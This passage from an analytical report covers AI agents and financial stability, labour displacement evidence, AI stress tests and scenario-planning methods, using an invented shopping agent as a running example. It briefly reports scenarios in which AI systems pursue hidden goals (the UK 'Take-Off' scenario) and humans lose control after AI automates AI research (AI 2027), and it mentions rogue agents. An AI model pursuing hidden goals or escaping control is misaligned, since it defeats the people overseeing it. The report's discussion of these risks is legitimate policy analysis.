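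This is reassuring about only one kind of herding. People in these experiments each have different information, and they make mistakes when they ignore it to follow others. Ten million copies of one agent reading the same headline would all have the same information, so they could act together without paying attention to one another.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, raised the concern at a central bankers' conference in Portugal in June 2026 that AI agents would all respond to one signal at the same moment, according to The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026). In the speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), she admitted that the speed of AI progress that spring had surprised the Bank. She also thought it unrealistic for a person to approve every action an agent takes, according to Banking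 Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*.

By November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee was warning that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments and leave less time to respond, even if each agent worked as intended. The committee still considered the use of agents in the most important financial functions to be limited (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). The same article reports an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers. Among firms that completed the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% let agents act within set restrictions, and only 2% gave them broad autonomy. The professional traders interviewed in St. Clair's *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*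 (2026) expected to keep their jobs for a while, partly because of the risk of rogue agents.

These findings mostly concern banks and trading firms, so they offer limited reassurance about agents that consumers install themselves. In June, a member of a Bank and FCA advisory group suggested that agents might drive customers' behaviour on a large scale and would then need strong controls, including a way to switch them off, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). Some banks have already restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts, as Business Quarter notes. Hong Kong's monetary authority launched a study in November that covers shopping agents, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong Launches Project SAGE to Study AI Agents in Finance* (2026).

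The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, reached a similar conclusion in a November 2024 report. It named correlated behaviour in markets as one of AI's main dangers, alongside reliance on a few suppliers, cyberattacks and poorly understood models. The FSB has since drawn up 12 practices for firms that adopt AI, on matters such as testing and incident handling. These could make each firm safer, but firms that follow all 12 may still behave alike in markets.

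In October 2024 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) reported that investment funds run by AI replaced their holdings about once a month, while typical actively managed funds took more than a year. Some of the AI funds also traded more during the turmoil of March 2020, which may have been herding. There were few such funds, and they used older kinds of AI, so this is a hint at most. The Bank's July report summarises a concern the IMF raised in 2026, that AI systems behave probabilistically while payment systems need the same result every time.

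Better evidence may come from Project Logos, in which the Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements (a bank for central banks) place language models in a simulated market as portfolio managers. The Bank said in July that the aim was to let central banks observe how these agents behave together.

### How displacement could reduce demand

When a firm replaces a worker with AI, the money it spent on the worker's wages goes to the firm's owners, to its customers through lower prices, or to the AI company. Total demand falls only if the recipients spend less of the money than the worker would have.

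Suppose, using invented figures, that displaced workers would have spent 90% of their wages and whoever gains the money spends 40%. For every $100 billion of lost wages, spending falls by $50 billion before anyone else reacts. In a $30 trillion economy where pay is half of all income, spending would fall by 1% if workers lost $600 billion in wages, or 4% of all pay. Most of the workers would probably find other jobs if this happened over ten years, but if it happened in one year, shops and restaurants that depended on their spending would start to lay off their own staff, and there could be a recession. Unemployment benefits or new investment would soften the effect.

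The decision to release a single product is a poor place to deal with this mechanism, because the mechanism results from the combined effects of hundreds of products. The shopping agent might put some small shops out of business and reduce the need for customer service staff, but it could not plausibly eliminate enough jobs to cause a recession. Its assessors can still estimate which jobs it affects and how fast, and pass the estimate to someone who adds up the effects across products.

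### What studies of jobs have found

The strongest evidence of displacement concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University analysed monthly records for millions of Americans from ADP, the largest US payroll company. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do and followed employment from before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 until July 2025. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, employment fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated where people mostly use AI to automate tasks rather than to help them work, and pay hardly changed.

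The 13% estimate is already adjusted for anything that affected a whole firm, because Brynjolfsson and his co-authors compared occupations within the same firm and month. This rules out the simplest rival explanation, that firms with many exposed jobs happened to have a few bad years. It doesn't rule out shocks that hit junior staff in exposed jobs in particular. American interest rates rose steeply in 2022, technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic, and a tax change made software development more expensive. To check for such shocks, the economists excluded technology firms and jobs that people can do from home, and the pattern remained. But the study wasn't a randomized experiment, so it can't prove that AI was the cause.

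*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) measured AI adoption more directly. It used CVs and job advertisements covering 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms, and counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for staff to build AI into its work. Junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, mainly because they hired fewer juniors rather than dismissing more. However, firms that already planned to hire fewer juniors may have been more likely to adopt AI, so adoption may not explain the whole decline.

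Other economists have found almost no effect on pay or hours. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked the answers to official records. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time, but the economists found no effect on earnings or hours and could rule out an average effect larger than 1%. This is the most precise evidence against large early effects, but the data end in 2024, before agents were common, and an average over all ages could hide losses among the youngest workers.

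In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab measured how quickly the mix of occupations across the American economy changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. The mix changed only slightly faster than it had when computers and the internet spread, and some of the shift began before ChatGPT. Their method would detect an upheaval across the economy but could easily miss a problem in a few occupations.

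Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, a company that sells AI models, reported similarly mixed evidence in *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026). They found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among the workers most exposed to AI, but they did find tentative signs that firms were hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs.

These results contradict one another less than they seem to. If young workers in the most exposed occupations made up 1% of the workforce, a 13% fall in their employment would reduce total employment by only 0.13%, which would be hard to detect in a national study. Together, the results probably mean that by 2025 AI had begun to make it harder to start a career in some occupations but hadn't yet caused widespread unemployment. None of the data cover the much more capable agents of late 2026.

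### What the official figures can show

American output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years. If firms had replaced 4% of all working hours with AI that year and produced the same amount, that alone would have raised output per hour by about 4%. So the rapid, economy-wide displacement that could cause a recession doesn't show up in this figure. But the figure can't show whether AI contributed some of the 2.1%.

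The share of income going to workers gives more cause for concern. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of American gross domestic income in the same quarter, and 2026 was on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929, as the International Business Times reported in December. Widespread automation would push the share down, but so would high profits at chipmakers, higher energy prices that benefit oil producers, or weaker competition. The share had also been drifting down for decades before ChatGPT, so a record low isn't by itself evidence about AI.

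The labour share and output per hour are more informative together than separately. A falling labour share with a sharp rise in output per hour would be consistent with rapid automation. The 2026 figures show a falling share with ordinary productivity growth, which several other explanations fit at least as well.

### The dispute over "wait and see"

In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) concluded that British financial regulators were not doing enough about AI. The inquiry, which focused on this question, began in February 2025 and received 84 written submissions, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). Jones's *Financial services exposed to ‘serious harm’ from AI risks* (2026) reports that the committee thought the regulators' "wait-and-see"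 approach put both the public and the financial system at risk.

The committee wanted the Bank of England and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests so that firms could prepare for shocks triggered by automated systems. It also asked the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 how consumer protection rules apply to AI, as Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026) reported. Finally, it asked the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud companies as critical suppliers by the same date, which would let financial regulators oversee them.

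The Bank rejected the criticism. Breeden's reply of 1 April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), listed years of guidance, surveys and meetings with firms. She agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis were valuable for AI and described three pieces of work: scenarios of how AI investment and adoption could affect the economy, AI scenarios in tests of cyber and operational resilience, and simulations with other countries of whether trading agents would herd. On critical suppliers, she reported that the Treasury was still gathering evidence and had designated none. The letter came out two weeks later, and Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported the Bank's denial.

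Both sides are partly right. The Bank was doing more than waiting, and within three months it published the scenario of a 45% fall in American shares. But that scenario tests a reversal of the investment boom, not the shock the committee had asked about, in which AI systems act alike. The herding simulations are closer to that shock, but they concern trading agents, and Breeden didn't commit the Bank to a separate exercise requiring firms to show they could survive an AI-driven shock.

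The value of waiting, discussed earlier, depends here on whether the authorities will learn enough in time. Breeden judged that firms weren't yet using advanced AI in a way that posed a systemic risk, but that the risk could increase rapidly. That is a reasonable case for studying the risk first, provided the studies finish before the agents come into use.

### How an AI stress test would work

In an ordinary stress test, the authority writes a severe but plausible scenario, such as a deep recession with falling house prices. Each bank estimates its losses and cash outflows, and the authority checks whether the bank would still have enough capital and cash. In a system-wide exercise, the authority then asks how each firm would respond, adds those responses to the scenario, and runs it again.

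Suppose a bank has $40 billion of deposits and $6 billion in cash or assets it can sell at once. 400,000 of its customers use the shopping agent, and they hold $2 billion of the deposits. A false report about the bank starts to spread, and the agents withdraw all $2 billion on the first day. The bank can easily cover this, but other customers may hear about the withdrawals and take out their money too. If they withdraw more than $4 billion of their $38 billion, or 10.5%, over the next two days, the bank runs out of ready cash.

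With the $500 daily limit on transfers, the agents can withdraw only $600 million in three days, and the bank can withstand withdrawals of up to 14.2% by everyone else. If other customers withdraw 15%, the bank needs emergency lending even with the limit. Working backwards from failure is called a reverse stress test. It suits AI well because assessors don't have to guess the probability of the false report. They can concentrate on whether withdrawals of 10% or 15% by other customers are believable, and on whether slower withdrawals would alarm people less.

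Banks' own records can't provide everything a real test would need. The authority would need copies of the agents to run in a closed environment, not just a description of how they should behave. It would also need to know which products share an underlying model, including products from companies that aren't banks, and to follow events minute by minute. It would have to repeat the tests after major model updates.

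At its June meeting, the advisory group reached some of the same conclusions. Its members thought that testing for contagion might require comparing results across firms, because errors that spread slowly may not be visible in any one firm's results. They preferred war games, in which participants act out a crisis to find weak points, over trying to predict what will happen.

### Early warning figures

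The figures worth tracking differ for each mechanism.

| Mechanism | Figure | What would be worrying | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated behaviour | Daily number of agents that move savings | Swings far larger than independent decisions would produce | Paydays and rent days also make people act together |
| Correlated behaviour | Share of agent-managed savings that depends on one underlying model | A rising share | Companies may not disclose their suppliers |
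| Displacement | Employment and hiring of people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations, compared with others | A gap that widens and spreads to older workers | Interest rates and past overhiring affect the same jobs |
| Displacement | Output per hour and labour's share of income, read together | Output per hour jumps while the share falls | Statisticians publish late and revise |
| Investment boom | AI companies' borrowing as a share of all corporate bonds | Rapid growth while their cash income falls | Some borrowing doesn't appear on company accounts |

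The company behind the shopping agent already has the first figure. If the number of movers usually differs from 300,000 by 5,000 instead of 540, the agents are not acting independently. The company should allow for paydays, then find out what else the agents have in common before a larger swing occurs.

### Can ordinary economic policy cope?

Economies have absorbed automation and financial panics before, and governments have tools for both. Deposit insurance removes most savers' reason to rush to withdraw their money, and central banks can lend to a sound bank that is short of cash. Stock exchanges can suspend trading when prices fall too fast. If job losses reduce spending, central banks can cut interest rates, and governments can cut taxes or pay more generous unemployment benefits. These tools work whatever causes the problem, so nobody needs to predict what AI will do. They also leave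 useful products on the market. The Bank's finding that British banks could survive a crash in AI shares supports relying on these tools, as does the lack of widespread job losses so far.

The argument is mostly convincing for an investment boom that reverses, but weaker for correlated behaviour because the tools take time to work. A central bank that takes a day to agree a loan can't help a bank that runs out of cash in an hour, so Danielsson and Uthemann want some lending to be automatic. The tools also apply mainly to banks and exchanges, not to the company that makes the shopping agent. A bank supervisor could make each bank hold more cash, but every bank and its customers would then pay for a risk that the agent's designers could reduce more cheaply, for instance by making the agents wait a random number of days before moving money.

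When AI displaces workers, governments can replace lost spending more easily than lost careers. A tax cut helps a 23-year-old pay the rent but doesn't provide the first job in which they would have learned to be a programmer. If firms stop training beginners, they may also run short of experienced staff ten years later, and changing interest rates can't fix that shortage.

Governments and central banks may also be less able to respond to economic shocks than in the past. In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that rising government debt was reducing countries' ability to handle future shocks, while high energy prices were adding to inflation. A central bank that is fighting inflation can't easily cut interest rates to support displaced workers, and a heavily indebted government may struggle to pay for large benefits. Ordinary policy may well be enough if displacement is slow and the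 economy is healthy, but it would be much less reliable if many firms replaced workers within a year or two while borrowing was already expensive.

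## Building scenarios and using them to decide

Ordinary economic policy could probably cope with AI in some futures but not in others, and nobody knows which future is coming. A decision-maker can still work out how each option would fare in several of them. A scenario is a consistent description of one possible future, written to test a decision rather than to predict what will happen, and most of the scenarios in a good set will never come true.

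### The procedure in seven steps

Most organisations follow roughly the same steps. For the shopping agent they could go like this:

1. Fix the decision. The company must choose between full release, a staged release to successively larger groups, and holding the agent back.
2. List the driving forces, such as who pays the company, how many rival agents use the same underlying model, how sellers respond and how high interest rates are.
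3. Pick the critical uncertainties, which are the forces that matter a lot and that nobody can predict. Smartphone ownership matters too, but it is easy to predict, so it can be the same in every scenario.
4. Write three to five scenarios. With only two, people tend to see a good future and a bad one and plan for something in between.
5. Test every option in every scenario, including the options nobody likes.
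6. Name signposts, which are observable events or figures that would show which scenario is coming about.
7. Set a date for revising the scenarios.

People often skip the first step. A group that starts from a broad topic such as "the future of AI" can spend months describing worlds in which all its options do equally well.

The third and fourth steps involve discarding many possible scenarios. CFG, a European think tank, prioritised the advanced AI scenarios most relevant to policymaking. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes how officials narrowed down an earlier set in 2023. They chose five critical uncertainties and defined two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. They then checked each pair of outcomes and dropped the combinations that made no sense. That left 13, from which experts voted for the five they found most varied and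 informative.

The fifth step usually takes place in a workshop. The American cybersecurity agency CISA (2023) advises organisers to send participants their scenario at least a week ahead and to brief the facilitators separately.

### Two axes and four futures

The best-known way to build scenarios is associated with the oil company Shell. In the early 1970s, Pierre Wack and other planners there wrote scenarios in which oil-producing countries sharply raised prices. Prices roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, and Wack later argued that the scenarios had helped Shell's managers react faster than their competitors. The simple grid that most people now use spread later, largely through Global Business Network, a consultancy co-founded by Peter Schwartz, who had run scenario planning at Shell.

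The planner chooses two critical uncertainties, draws them as crossing axes and writes one scenario for each quadrant. The World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* (2026) does this for employment in 2030, with AI's progress on one axis and the workforce's readiness on the other. For the shopping agent, the axes could be who pays the company and how many models the market depends on.

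| | Users pay a subscription | Sellers pay commission |
|---|---|---|
| **Many different models** | Benign use | Quiet steering of purchases |
| **A few shared models** | Correlated shock to savings | Steering and shock together |

The grid is worth drawing because of its bottom right quarter, the future in which both happen and the company has less commission income just when it has to compensate savers. Assessors who list their worries one at a time could easily miss that future.

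The method works badly if the axes aren't independent. If companies that earn their money from commission also tend to rent the cheapest shared model, the top right quarter will be nearly empty. Two axes also leave out every other uncertainty. The Government Office for Science now scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties, which covers more but is harder to draw.

### Searching thousands of computed futures

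Robust decision making reverses the procedure by starting with a plan. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND, an American research institute, set out the method in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* in 2003. Analysts run the plan through hundreds or thousands of computed futures and search the results for the conditions under which it fails. They discuss how likely those conditions are only after finding them. When RAND researchers did this for a water agency in southern California, they found that its long-term plan was vulnerable mainly if rainfall declined, imported supplies shrank more than expected and less rain soaked into the ground.

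The bank from the earlier stress test has $40 billion of deposits and $6 billion of ready cash, and the shopping agent's users hold $2 billion of the deposits. Suppose analysts vary two unknowns evenly across their ranges: the share of agents that react to a false report over three days, from 0 to 100%, and the share of their money that other customers withdraw, from 0 to 20%.

| Measure | Futures in which the bank runs out of cash |
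|---|---|
| No limit on the agents | 34% |
| Limit of $500 a day per user | 25% |
| Agents can't move savings at all | 21% |

These percentages aren't probabilities, because they depend on the range of withdrawals the analysts chose to consider. If the analysts had assumed that other customers could withdraw up to 40%, the first figure would have risen to 67% without any change at the bank.

The bank survives under all three measures if other customers withdraw less than 10.5% of their money, and fails under all three if they withdraw more than 15.8%. The choice of measure matters only between those two figures, so the company and the regulator should look for evidence about that range. A regulator who fears withdrawals of 20% needs emergency lending, because even a ban on the agent's transfers wouldn't save the bank.

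Scenarios generated by a computer model contain only what the modeller put in. If the model leaves out rival agents built on the same system, running it more times won't reveal the damage they could do.

### Playing governments and companies

Some outcomes depend on how people react to one another, which is hard to compute. In a tabletop exercise, participants play the organisations involved and a facilitator decides what follows from their choices.

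Intelligence Rising is the best-known exercise of this kind about AI. Shahar Avin, Ross Gruetzemacher and James Fox described an early form of it in 2020. Players act as governments and AI companies, and choose in each round what to develop, what to keep secret and whom to cooperate with. In a 2024 paper covering 43 games, the facilitators reported recurring patterns: races between players made the situation less stable, players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them last, and cybersecurity mattered a great deal.

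These patterns could occur in reality, but they are weak evidence about how real governments behave. Players don't suffer the losses their countries do in the game, and the designers' assumptions about racing shape the rules. The paper relies on the facilitators' observations, which can show that players found the problems complicated but not whether they later made different decisions at work.

An exercise is better at exposing gaps in a plan. For the shopping agent, a dozen people could spend an afternoon playing the company, a rival, two banks, a regulator, small sellers and a newspaper. The facilitator announces that it is Saturday morning and a false report about one of the banks is spreading. If the company's real head of operations is playing and can't name the person authorized to pause all transfers, the plan has a gap, even if the rest of the game was unrealistic.

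### Three rules, three answers

Suppose the company has chosen three scenarios for the shopping agent and left the combined one for later. The invented figures below show the net benefit to everyone affected, on a scale where full release in benign use is worth 100.

| Option | Benign use | Quiet steering | Correlated shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 100 | 20 | −200 |
| Staged release | 80 | 50 | −40 |
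| Holding back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Staged release loses some benefit in the first scenario because some people get the agent later. It does better than full release in the second scenario because the company would notice the steering while the agent still had few users.

A decision-maker using maximin compares only the worst outcomes, which are −200, −40 and 0, and chooses to hold back. They would still hold back if the worst outcome of a staged release were −1, so they should first check whether the decision meets Gardiner's conditions for using maximin.

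The statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951. It defines an option's regret in a scenario as the difference between its result and that of the best option available in the same scenario.

| Option | Benign use | Quiet steering | Correlated shock | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 0 | 30 | 200 | 200 |
| Staged release | 20 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Holding back | 100 | 50 | 0 | 100 |

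Staged release has the smallest maximum regret, so the minimax regret rule selects it. Unlike maximin, this rule counts a forgone benefit as a loss, so it can't favour holding back merely because inaction changes nothing.

Calculating expected value requires probabilities. If these are 90% for benign use, 8% for steering and 2% for a shock, the expected value is 90 + 1.6 − 4 = 87.6 for full release, 72 + 4 − 0.8 = 75.2 for staged release and 0 for holding back. Maximizing expected value therefore means choosing full release.

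The disagreement between the rules shows which facts matter. It would be a mistake to count it as one vote for each option, or to pick the rule that gives the answer somebody already wanted. If the probability of steering stays at 8% and the probability of a shock rises at the expense of benign use, full release has the highest expected value until the probability of a shock reaches about 9%. Above that, staged release is best, and holding back becomes best only above about 65%. Hardly anyone would estimate the probability of a shock to be that high, so the company can stop arguing about holding the agent back and find out whether the probability could plausibly be 9%.

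The probability of steering matters much less. If the probability of a shock is 2%, the probability of steering would have to reach about 33% before staged release became better than full release.

The table also shows that staged release saves 160 points in a shock but gives up 12.4 on average if the company's 2% estimate of the chance of a shock is right. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how far the company trusts the estimate. Under Stewart's two-step rule, described earlier, the company would choose staged release if experts couldn't rule out a 20% chance of a shock, and full release if they could rule out anything above 5%.

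A known flaw of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose a manager proposes letting the agent invest borrowed money, which would yield 300 in benign use, 0 with steering and −400 in a shock. Its largest regret is 400, too high for it to be chosen under the rule. But it raises the best result in benign use from 100 to 300, which increases every other option's regret there. The largest regrets become 200 for full release, 220 for staged release and 300 for holding back, so full release is now the choice under the rule. The company should include only options that someone would seriously carry out, and agree on the list before anyone calculates the regrets.

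### The British government's five futures

The Government Office for Science published its current scenarios with the AI Security Institute and the technology department in June 2026. AI progress slows in two of them, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, and continues in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. In Take-Off, AI systems outperform experts at nearly all mental work and pursue hidden goals of their own.

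The officials left out any action by the British government so that departments could test their policies against each future. They also didn't say how likely each scenario was. For each policy, they recommend asking what would help or hinder it in each scenario, who would gain or lose, and which actions make sense in more than one scenario. They separately recommend testing the effects of shocks, including the failure of a policy that everyone expects to work. For the shopping agent, that would mean asking what happens if a bug lets the agents ignore the transfer limit.

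The office reports that departments across government used the earlier set of scenarios, published in 2025, to test policies. Its main example for the new set is the Department of Health and Social Care. Officials there assumed that AI would become highly capable and kept only the three scenarios in which progress continues or accelerates. They extended these further into the future and, in interviews, asked clinicians, regulators and others whether the scenarios were credible and what they would mean for patients and staff.

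The account describes how the officials improved their scenarios but doesn't mention any policy that changed as a result. Any changes may have come later or not been public. Dropping the two slow scenarios was risky. A plan to train fewer doctors because AI will do much of their work could succeed in all three remaining scenarios but fail badly in Slow Burn, where AI is still worse than skilled people at important tasks.

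### The OECD's four trajectories

In February 2026 the OECD published four scenarios for AI capabilities in 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) gives them no probabilities because the experts consulted had little confidence in their own forecasts. Most of the experts expected something between slower and continued progress but considered a wide range of futures plausible.

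The work had at least one traceable use, as a contribution to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. Contributing to another report does not show that it changed a decision.

The first scenario also dated quickly. Hobbs and colleagues used evidence up to October 2025, and in this scenario AI stays at about that level until 2030, handling tasks that take people hours. In February 2026, when the paper came out, leading models could already complete software tasks that take people about 12 hours half the time, according to figures cited by the Government Office for Science. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than the scenario describes. Anyone using the paper in late 2026 should raise the scenario's assumed level of AI capability before testing a policy against it.

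### AI 2027 and its revisions

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*. Unlike the government scenario sets, it tells one detailed story with two endings. In it, AI systems take over AI research during 2027, and then either a race continues until humans lose control or the leading company slows down in time.

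The story attracted a lot of attention, and JD Vance, the American vice-president, mentioned in an interview the following month that he had read it. For a decision-maker, its most valuable feature is its many dated, numerical predictions, which the authors have kept checking.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised that estimate to about 75% in July. Meanwhile, they moved their forecasts earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) shortened the forecasts slightly again. It also introduced new measures, such as how much AI speeds up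 programmers, because nobody knew what task length would correspond to fully automated coding.

The largest change came on 10 November. The evaluation group METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put actual progress five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also estimate a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

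Less than three months earlier, the probability of this much acceleration by November was below 4% in even the most aggressive model from Lifland and colleagues. Such an unlikely result strongly suggests that something was wrong with the model, and they looked for the fault without reaching a firm conclusion. METR's estimate is also uncertain, since METR wouldn't have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. At the low end, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2.

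The update did change the authors' recommendation, and they now call it incredibly urgent to pause or pace the most advanced AI development. A single date is also a poor basis for a plan, because a company that had timed its safeguards for 2029 would have had to redo its plan twice within a year. The shopping agent's assessors don't need to know when AI research will be automated. But they should revise their scenarios every three months and whenever the underlying model changes, because a more capable agent could act in ways that no earlier test covered.

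### The Citrini scenario

On 22 February 2026 Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a scenario written as a memo dated June 2028. In it, American unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its peak. Companies have replaced office workers with AI and spent part of the savings on more AI. The displaced workers spend less, which reduces other companies' sales, and those companies cut staff too.

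In this scenario, shopping agents compare every price, cancel forgotten subscriptions and avoid the 2–3% fee on card payments, which removes the profits of many companies that depended on customers' impatience or inertia. Users gain from most of this. But the scenario also suggests a chain of harm that the assessors of the invented shopping agent hadn't considered, in which agents pay through cheaper channels and banks lose their income from cards. The company could track this by measuring the share of purchases its agent makes without a card.

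The memo's preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". On the next trading day, the Dow Jones index fell by about 800 points. Small (2026) reported in *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* that IBM lost 13% and the software companies Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler lost more than 9% each. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests this drop may have been the first market dip partly caused by self-published fiction.

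Nobody can say how much of the fall the memo caused. The economist Paul Krugman thought the memo might have played a role, although it contained no new facts. But in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, he also pointed out that investors were already nervous about new American tariffs and a possible attack on Iran.

The trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal within days. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, the firm pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11% in a year. It argued that replacing office workers on this scale would need so much computing power that the price of computing would rise until some people were cheaper than machines. It also argued that the scenario holds only if income from work collapses and the owners of capital spend none of their gains.

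The last point goes too far. The earlier arithmetic on displacement showed that demand can fall even if the owners spend much of their gains, as long as they spend less than the workers would have. Krugman accepts that the losers would cut their spending but expects lower prices to leave everyone else with more to spend. He thinks AI could cause a recession only if debt forced the losers to cut back by much more than the winners increased their spending, and he saw no evidence of that. Citrini Research does include debt, both office workers' mortgages and loans to software companies. So the two sides disagree largely about how indebted the losers would be, which central banks can measure.

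In a milder scenario, output per person could grow for decades while wages stagnate, without a crash. Lichtenberg describes such a period in industrialising Britain, called the "Engels' pause".

Nine months later, it was possible to check one of the memo's figures. In the scenario, output per hour is growing by October 2026 at rates not seen since the 1950s. The official figures discussed earlier show that it grew at an ordinary rate while workers' share of income fell. That fits the pause better than the spiral, although AI may not be the cause.

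The memo may have moved share prices, but there is little sign that it led a government or company to change a policy. A scenario can also do harm. Fortune (2026) reported warnings that panic over unverified stories could slow economic growth. A regulator that publishes a scenario about a bank run should use an invented bank and also publish a calmer, equally detailed scenario.

### Does scenario work improve decisions?

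Much of the evidence for scenario planning consists of success stories such as Shell's, usually told by the people who did the planning. Organisations that planned carefully and did badly are less likely to write about it.

Experiments give modest support for using scenarios. In the early 1990s the decision researcher Paul Schoemaker asked business students to estimate ranges for uncertain quantities, and found that the ranges widened after the students worked with several scenarios. Most people's ranges are too narrow, so this is usually an improvement. In 2013 Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found that students who went through a scenario process were less swayed by how a problem was worded. These studies measured how people think over a short period, and don't show that companies or governments that use scenarios get better results. That would be very hard to test, because the organisations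 that choose to use scenarios differ from the rest in other ways.

Scenarios can also distort judgement. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 professional forecasters at a conference. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year, and gave an average of 0.14%. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off, and gave an average of 0.47%. The second estimate should not have been higher, because relations break off in every future where both events happen. Adding the invasion made the story more believable by giving a reason for the break, even though it made the story less probable.

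Philip Tetlock found a related problem in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). When he had experts break down the possible futures of countries such as Canada into more and more detailed scenarios, the probabilities they assigned added up to more than 100%. Open-minded experts were especially prone to this, because they could imagine how almost anything might happen.

For the shopping agent, this effect could reverse the decision. Suppose the assessors put the probability of a correlated shock at 2%, then read four vivid pages about savers queuing outside a bank and raise it to 10%, taking the extra 8 points from benign use. Full release is now worth 63.6 and staged release 65.6, so the recommendation switches to staged release without any new evidence. The assessors can reduce the problem by estimating the probabilities before anyone writes the stories, making them add up to 100%, and giving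 each scenario the same length. If they later want to change a figure, they should have to name the evidence.

Scenarios should still be vivid, because people ignore futures they can't picture, and a concrete story helps a group notice practical problems, such as having no one who can pause transfers. The story is for finding weaknesses in a plan, and its persuasiveness shouldn't count as evidence that it will come true.

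### How a failed exercise looks

The most common failure is treating one scenario as the plan. People start calling it the "base case" or the "most realistic" one, and move the others to an appendix. An outsider can check for this by asking the managers what they would do differently if the shopping agent turned out to be steering purchases. If they can only explain why that won't happen, they have gone back to relying on a single forecast.

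A scenario exercise can also fail by leaving every option unchanged. To check for this, the company should write down its preferred option, including the terms, before the exercise begins and compare it with what it decides afterwards. If the plan is the same, the exercise may still have worked, since some plans hold up under a fair test. In that case, the record should show which scenario came closest to changing the plan, and how close it came.

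Failure to check the signposts takes the longest to notice. Each signpost needs a figure to track, a person to report it and a date for reporting. For the correlated shock, the head of risk could report every month how far the daily number of agents moving savings typically differs from the usual 300,000, and the company would reopen the decision if that gap passed 5,000. Six months after the release, a director can test whether anyone is monitoring the signpost by asking the head of risk for last month's figure and seeing whether they already have it.

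## Choosing a proportionate measure and the terms for lifting it

A company that chooses a staged release must still decide how many people get the agent first, what result would make it stop, and when the restrictions end. A regulator who wants a compulsory measure must make the same decisions. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* catalogues more than 2,200 ways to reduce AI risks, drawn from 47 frameworks. Most of those that restrict a release belong to one of the types below, listed roughly from lightest to heaviest.

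| Measure | Harm it suits | Main weakness | For the shopping agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and disclosure | Slow, reversible harm, or harm with thin evidence | Protects nobody unless someone acts on the findings | Daily transfer totals go to a bank regulator |
| User cap | Harm that grows with the number of users | Doesn't reduce the harm to each user | No more than 100,000 users |
| Feature limit | Harm from one identifiable function | People who need the function lose it | No more than $500 of savings moved a day |
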